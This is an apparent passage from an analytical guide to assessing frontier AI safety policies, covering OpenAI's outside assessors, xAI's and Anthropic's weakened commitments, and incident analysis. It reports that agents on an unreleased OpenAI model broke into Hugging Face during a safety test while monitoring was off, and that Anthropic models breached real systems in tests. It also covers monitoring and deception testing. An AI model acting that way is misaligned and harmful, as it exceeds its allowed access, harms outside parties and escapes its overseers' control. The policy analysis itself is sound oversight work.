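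Transluce's six-week engagement won't end until mid-January 2027 and Apollo's lasts four months, so for now an assessor can judge the terms of both engagements but not their final findings. When the reports come out, she should look first for the lists of refused requests.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who, according to Mowshowitz, had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. He says the stated reason was some form of improper information sharing during a safety collaboration with outsiders. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

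The former employees say OpenAI is retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to drop quietly. Mikita Balesni said that in the week he left, he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more, and he said nobody had a good answer. All three argue that the new arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

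Both accounts can be true. The three could have broken a confidentiality rule while OpenAI was narrowing the access it had promised. To judge the dismissals, an assessor would need to know what the three shared, what the rule said at the time, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar sharing by others.

Even with this question unsettled, staff who remember that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders may say less to the next evaluator, as Mowshowitz warns. OpenAI could reassure them by publishing a rule on what employees may tell evaluators and promising not to discipline anyone who follows it.

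#### The promise in the White House accord

OpenAI presents the four assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying it agreed in the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The accord isn't binding, and this promise requires less than Altman's. An outsider who confirms that a monitoring system works has assessed a safety control, even if they lack an employee's access and don't ask whether monitoring is enough. Mowshowitz thinks it plausible that OpenAI is meeting the accord but falling short of the 12 September pledge, which he says the company's announcement doesn't mention.

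### Which reviews could find a policy unjustified

Mowshowitz's most important criticism is that none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Their tasks also don't cover the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework or how much risk OpenAI accepts. The assessors could still show that a factual claim is wrong.

| Arrangement | Could it find a breach of the policy? | Could it find the reasons or evidence inadequate? |
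|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Yes, of the main procedures | No |
| Anthropic's section 3.6 review | Only in passing | Yes, for the risk report and any part of the policy it relies on |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Not its task | Yes, for claims about covert misbehaviour |
| METR at OpenAI | Not its task | Yes, if tests and monitors missed misbehaviour in the training run |
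| Transluce at OpenAI | Not its task | Yes, for the alignment tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not its task | Only by finding faults in a model that contradict a safety claim |

A finding from one of OpenAI's assessors could matter a great deal to a substantive review. If Transluce reported that the tests for deception miss most deception, for example, any decision that depended on those tests would lose its support. Someone would still have to determine which decisions those were and whether other evidence could replace the tests, which isn't part of Transluce's assignment.

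Section 3.6 comes closest to a review that could find a policy unjustified, but a reviewer working under it could assess the policy only by reviewing a particular risk report. In a direct review of the policy, the reviewer would assess whether the reasons and evidence support the policy's threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards, and whether the developer can defend the remaining risk to the people exposed to it. The reviewer would have access to the evidence behind each step and the right to publish a negative finding, and the developer would have a set date for its reply. Anthropic could add most of this by extending section 3.6 to the policy itself whenever it makes a major revision.

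## Reassessing a policy after revisions and incidents

An assessment of a safety policy goes out of date quickly. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, about one every four months, so a new version can easily replace the one under review before the reviewer finishes. The models change too, so METR's May 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't establish how capable Anthropic's July models were.

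The threat may change even if the policy and the model stay the same. Stelling and colleagues point out that new methods of attack, or better software for running a model as an agent, can make old safeguards inadequate. Evidence also becomes outdated. Anthropic says laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish.

An assessor should date her verdict, state which version of the policy and which models it covers, and list what would require a new assessment. For a weapons filter, the list might include a more capable model and any change to the wording of the threshold. She should also set a date to reassess the policy if none of these happens.

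### Telling learning from weakening

Revision isn't a fault in itself, and METR lists plans for updating among the common elements of safety policies. But a developer that loosens a rule may have learned that the rule was useless or may simply have found it expensive, and the new text can look the same in both cases. Five questions help to separate the two:

1. Is there a change log that covers every change?
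2. Does the stated reason cite evidence the developer lacked when it made the commitment?
3. Would the developer have accepted that reason before the change became convenient?
4. How close was the change to a release?
5. What replaced the old commitment?

The assessor should compare the two versions of the policy herself, since a change log may leave out changes its author considered minor. For the third question, she can check whether the developer gave the same reason in earlier statements, or ask whether it would accept that reason from a rival.

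The timing of a policy change is easy to over-interpret. If a company releases a major model every 120 days and changes its policy on a random day, the change has a 12% chance of falling in the two weeks before a release. If it releases one every 42 days, the chance is 33%. Timing is much stronger evidence when the old rule would have delayed the next release.

A new commitment should serve the same purpose as the one it replaces. If a developer replaces a limit on risk with a promise to publish its reasoning, the public learns more but loses the protection of the limit.

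### xAI's changes of 2025

xAI published a draft policy in February 2025 and a final one in August. Stelling and colleagues compared the two and found several weaker commitments, with no clear justification for the changes.

| Subject | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of safeguards | xAI committed to tests by external red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses | No such commitment; xAI "may" show vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications |
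| Law enforcement | xAI committed to notifying it immediately | xAI "may notify" it |
| General wording | "Would" | "May" |

Without a log or a stated reason, the assessor can't tell whether xAI had new evidence or would have accepted the same reasoning earlier. The timing doesn't count heavily against xAI, because it had already released Grok 4 in July, before the August text set a lower standard for later models. Letting someone read an unredacted document is a poor replacement for outside testing, because the reader doesn't try to break the safeguards it describes.

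A company might reasonably promise less in a final policy than in a draft, especially if its lawyers expect regulators to enforce the text. Requiring red teams to be "vetted" also makes sense if they will see dangerous details. Stelling and colleagues add that xAI's practice may not have changed. But legal caution explains only why xAI wrote "may", not why its safeguards no longer need a guaranteed outside test.

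The assessor should record the change as unexplained and ask xAI whether outsiders have tested its safeguards since August 2025. If they have, xAI could easily restore the commitment. If they haven't, xAI should say what evidence it relies on instead.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic gave far more explanation when it dropped a more important promise, its commitment to pause, in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. It mainly argued that a developer that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead. It also described three ways its original plan had failed.

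One problem was that the thresholds in Anthropic's policy turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were too inconclusive for that.

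Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety. Finally, the safeguards needed for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so leniently that it was sure to meet them. To its credit, it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

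#### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 according to GovAI, defended it in a blog post, arguing that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. The company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the required protection against hostile states in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. This put staff under pressure to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. He expected them to be more honest in a risk report, because a finding of high risk would no longer shut the company down.

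He thought a safety target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The old policy had pushed many parts of Anthropic to cooperate on filters against weapons misuse, and he thought the company wouldn't have made them as strong without it. A target that nobody expected to reach didn't guide staff in this way.

Karnofsky also denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a central aim. He had wanted safety policies to make companies build safeguards, to test rules that governments could later adopt, and to create agreement about the risks. He accepted that a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, which he said he had described in a private document. An assessor should ask to see that document because, for most models, Anthropic's policy no longer specifies when the company should pause alone.

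The point about incentives is persuasive, but it supports more than one remedy. GovAI compares three options: keep the promise and honour it, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. It prefers the last. If staff can't judge a threshold fairly because the consequences are too serious, a fourth option would have been to keep the consequences and let outsiders make the judgement, though Anthropic could reply that few qualified reviewers existed. GovAI also suggests smaller promises that Anthropic could have made alone, such as requiring the board's approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability level.

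#### People who relied on the promise

Some critics say that Anthropic employees had explicitly told them the policy bound the company, and that people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. But Anthropic's public statements are enough to show that the promise existed. GovAI quotes the company describing its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

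A careful reader could have found the escape clause in a footnote. GovAI thinks Anthropic still gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. Karnofsky partly agrees, since he wishes the original policy had looked less like a set of unilateral commitments.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that if you have led people to expect something of you, and they stand to lose by relying on it, you must take reasonable steps to prevent that loss. A timely warning is often enough. Karnofsky began pressing for the rewrite in February 2025, yet Anthropic repeated the promise in version 2.2 that May. Someone who joined the company that summer because of the promise would have wanted to know that a senior adviser was trying to remove it. Companies can't announce every internal proposal, but Anthropic could have said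 that the commitment was under review. It may have treated people who relied on the promise badly, even if version 3.0 is the better policy.

#### What the five questions show

Anthropic's explanation is much better than xAI's, though it has gaps. For example, GovAI found no reason in the new policy for removing radiological and nuclear risks.

The experience with ambiguous thresholds and the slow response of governments were new evidence, but the danger that careful companies would fall behind careless ones was already known. METR raised it in 2023, when it first described such policies, and recommended an exception for that case. Anthropic included only a very narrow exception in its first policy. The company therefore knew of this reason from the start, but gave it much more weight once keeping the promise looked likely to put the company at a disadvantage.

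The timing of version 3.0 is hard to interpret. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month, after surveying staff on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. If the answer had been yes, the old policy would have required the company to explain in an affirmative case how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept a version of the next higher one. Anthropic hadn't concluded that Opus 4.6 was past the old threshold, so the change didn't exempt that model from the requirement, but later models might soon have triggered it. The company says it wanted to revise the policy before it reached the higher levels. That timing fits a company that had honestly concluded the promise was unworkable, but it also fits one that merely wanted to avoid having to keep it.

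Anthropic replaced the promise with risk reports every three to six months and a roadmap of public safety goals, which it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. It kept its existing safeguards and, according to GovAI, promised a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. The risk reports have already proved useful, since METR could criticize the staff survey only because Anthropic had published a report that relied on it. But the reports can't stop a release, and GovAI expects that Anthropic would face less scrutiny for admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report than for breaking a promise to pause.

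Anthropic has given good reasons for dropping a promise it didn't expect to keep. But apart from two narrow promises about its most advanced future models, it has put little in that promise's place that could stop a dangerous model, and it hasn't justified leaving that gap.

### Judging a young policy by how it improves

Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that critics were asking too much of early policies. He made this argument fourteen months before version 3.0, when he was already advising Anthropic. Nobody could say rigorously how much a future model would help someone make a weapon, he argued, and this might not change until dangerous models existed. Risk management in other industries had taken decades to mature, and he thought it unattractive and unrealistic either to halt AI for that long or to leave it without any rules in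 the meantime.

Karnofsky wanted companies to release a safety policy early and then improve it, as they would the first version of a product. He expected such policies to be "under-explained and under-justified". Critics might do better to check how often companies revise these policies, and whether they list their main open questions and eventually resolve them, than to attack the policies for lacking rigour.

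A provisional rule can be reasonable. A company might write, "We have set this threshold by guesswork, and we will replace it when our laboratory trial ends in June." Readers then have an honest reason for the rule and a date on which to judge it, both of which they would lack if the policy presented the same guess as settled.

Companies have a mixed record on the measures Karnofsky proposed. Anthropic revised its policy often. OpenAI published its policy in December 2023, updated it only in April 2025, and announced a rewrite in August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the text still dated from 2023. The table shows what happened to four open questions, based on Anthropic's account and the study by Stelling and colleagues.

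| Open question | Early answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| How can a company stop novices getting weapons help from its model? | Anthropic's policy called for strong protection against misuse | Anthropic developed filters and put them into use in May 2025 |
| What safeguards will the most capable models need? | In 2023 Anthropic left its higher safety levels largely undefined, to be filled in later | Version 3.0 dropped those levels without having defined them |
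| How will a company notice risks it hasn't listed? | OpenAI's first policy set up a dedicated workstream | Nine of twelve companies scored 0% on this, and none scored above 10% |
| How much faster must AI research become to count as dangerous? | Google DeepMind gave the example of twice the 2020–2024 rate | Version 3.0 of its policy refers only to "historical rates" |

Companies made progress on the filters, which were mainly an engineering problem. They did worse on questions whose answers would have restricted their future decisions. Counting revisions also isn't enough, since Google DeepMind made this threshold vaguer when it updated its policy.

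The direction of the changes is more informative. If early policies were as likely to be too strict as too lenient, the chance that eight independent corrections would all loosen them is 1 in 256. A developer whose changes all loosen its policy should explain why the first version was so consistently too strict. Anthropic's changes have gone both ways. It narrowed its security rule and dropped its pause commitment, but later gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews.

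Karnofsky's case for patience is also weaker now than when he made it. In 2024 he could say that the concern was about hypothetical systems, with no incidents to study. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model, Astra, had met its Critical threshold for cyberattacks, the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. Developers can now study dangerous abilities in real models, so they have less excuse for making claims without evidence.

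Slow improvement also becomes more dangerous as the risk grows. OpenAI took 16 months to replace its first policy. Leaving a gap in a policy open for that long adds about a 0.013% chance of catastrophe if the gap adds 0.01% a year, and about 1.3% if it adds 1% a year. An assessor could reasonably accept a guess that is labelled as one in a company's first policy, but by the third version she should expect evidence, or at least an account of how the company tried to get it.

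### What an incident counts against

If someone uses a company's model to get instructions for a weapon, whether its safety policy has failed depends on how the incident happened, though critics will probably say that it has.

If the filter was running and staff had followed every rule, the harm counts against the policy's adequacy. If an employee had turned the filter off without the required approval, the harm counts against the company's adherence. If the person used an unreleased copy of the model and the policy applied only to released ones, the harm counts against the policy's coverage. In that last case, the company's compliance is no defence of the policy, because the company chose what the policy would cover.

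An assessor reviewing an incident should ask whether the policy covered the situation, whether the company followed it, and whether following it would have prevented the harm. The answer to more than one of these questions can be no. If an employee turned off a required filter that would have missed the request anyway, the company broke its policy and the policy was inadequate. Frequent breaches can also point to a bad policy, for example if it sets a testing deadline that competent staff can't meet.

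Minor incidents deserve the same analysis as serious ones because they may reveal weaknesses that could allow severe harm next time. However, an incident doesn't show that a policy failed if the harm was far below the level the policy is meant to prevent.

### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's rules

In July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. OpenAI said the model was not Astra (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

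The attack counts most clearly against the coverage of OpenAI's policy. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and required them during development only if the model had "Critical" capability. OpenAI didn't rate any model Critical until September, so in July it wasn't treating the model behind the attack as one that needed safeguards during development. The attack showed that a High model can harm outsiders while the company is still testing it, so OpenAI can't justify the rule for High models by assuming that they become dangerous only when outsiders can use them.

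OpenAI's assessment of the model may have been wrong too. Constantin reports that the company's monitoring wasn't running on the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. The Critical definition includes carrying out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. If the model met that definition before July, the policy did cover it, and OpenAI's tests missed that the model was Critical. An assessor would need the test results from before the attack to find out. She should also ask whether running the agents inside the company counted as deployment, because if it did, the rule for High models might have applied.

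California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI broke its own rules, but this remains in dispute. The assessor also has to check both the *Preparedness Framework* and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations and which covers cyber offence among other risks. The two overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently, so an incident could fall under only one of them.

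#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI changed its practice before it changed its policy. By 18 August it had paused two weeks of training on models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it would delay its largest planned run until it had "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as the earlier Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

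OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese says in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that teams must stop for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. After another incident in September, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that this pause lasted 11 days. These pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work on its own, but they don't refute Karnofsky's concern, which was about pauses that could last for years.

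On 18 August, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that its models were reaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, which dated largely from 2023, and that the rewrite wasn't solely a response to the attack.

Two later OpenAI documents address the gap in coverage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards during research and internal use as well as after release. But the September document offers "initial guidelines" and treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and the framework to codify them is still in preparation.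 Nobody can check compliance with an aspiration, so an assessor should ask which of these practices are binding on staff now.

OpenAI's changes do well on the questions about learning and weakening, because the company had new evidence and accepted delays and higher costs. The rewrite still needs checking, because it lets OpenAI move the Critical threshold just after one of its models has crossed it. When the new text appears, the assessor should check whether Astra would still count as Critical, whether a Critical model still needs safeguards during development, and whether High models now need them too. She should also look for a published reason for each change. California requires one for material changes to the framework a company publishes under SB 53, but OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose, so it isn't clear that a change to the Preparedness Framework alone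 would require one.

An outsider could have noticed the gap in coverage long before the attack. Anyone who read in April 2025 that safeguards during development began only at the Critical level could have asked what protected the public from a High model during testing. Assessors should now ask other developers the same question, especially since Anthropic has found that its own models breached real systems during tests. Anthropic's risk reports cover internal-only models if the company decides they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. An assessor should ask how it decides this for a model still in training, and who checks the decision.
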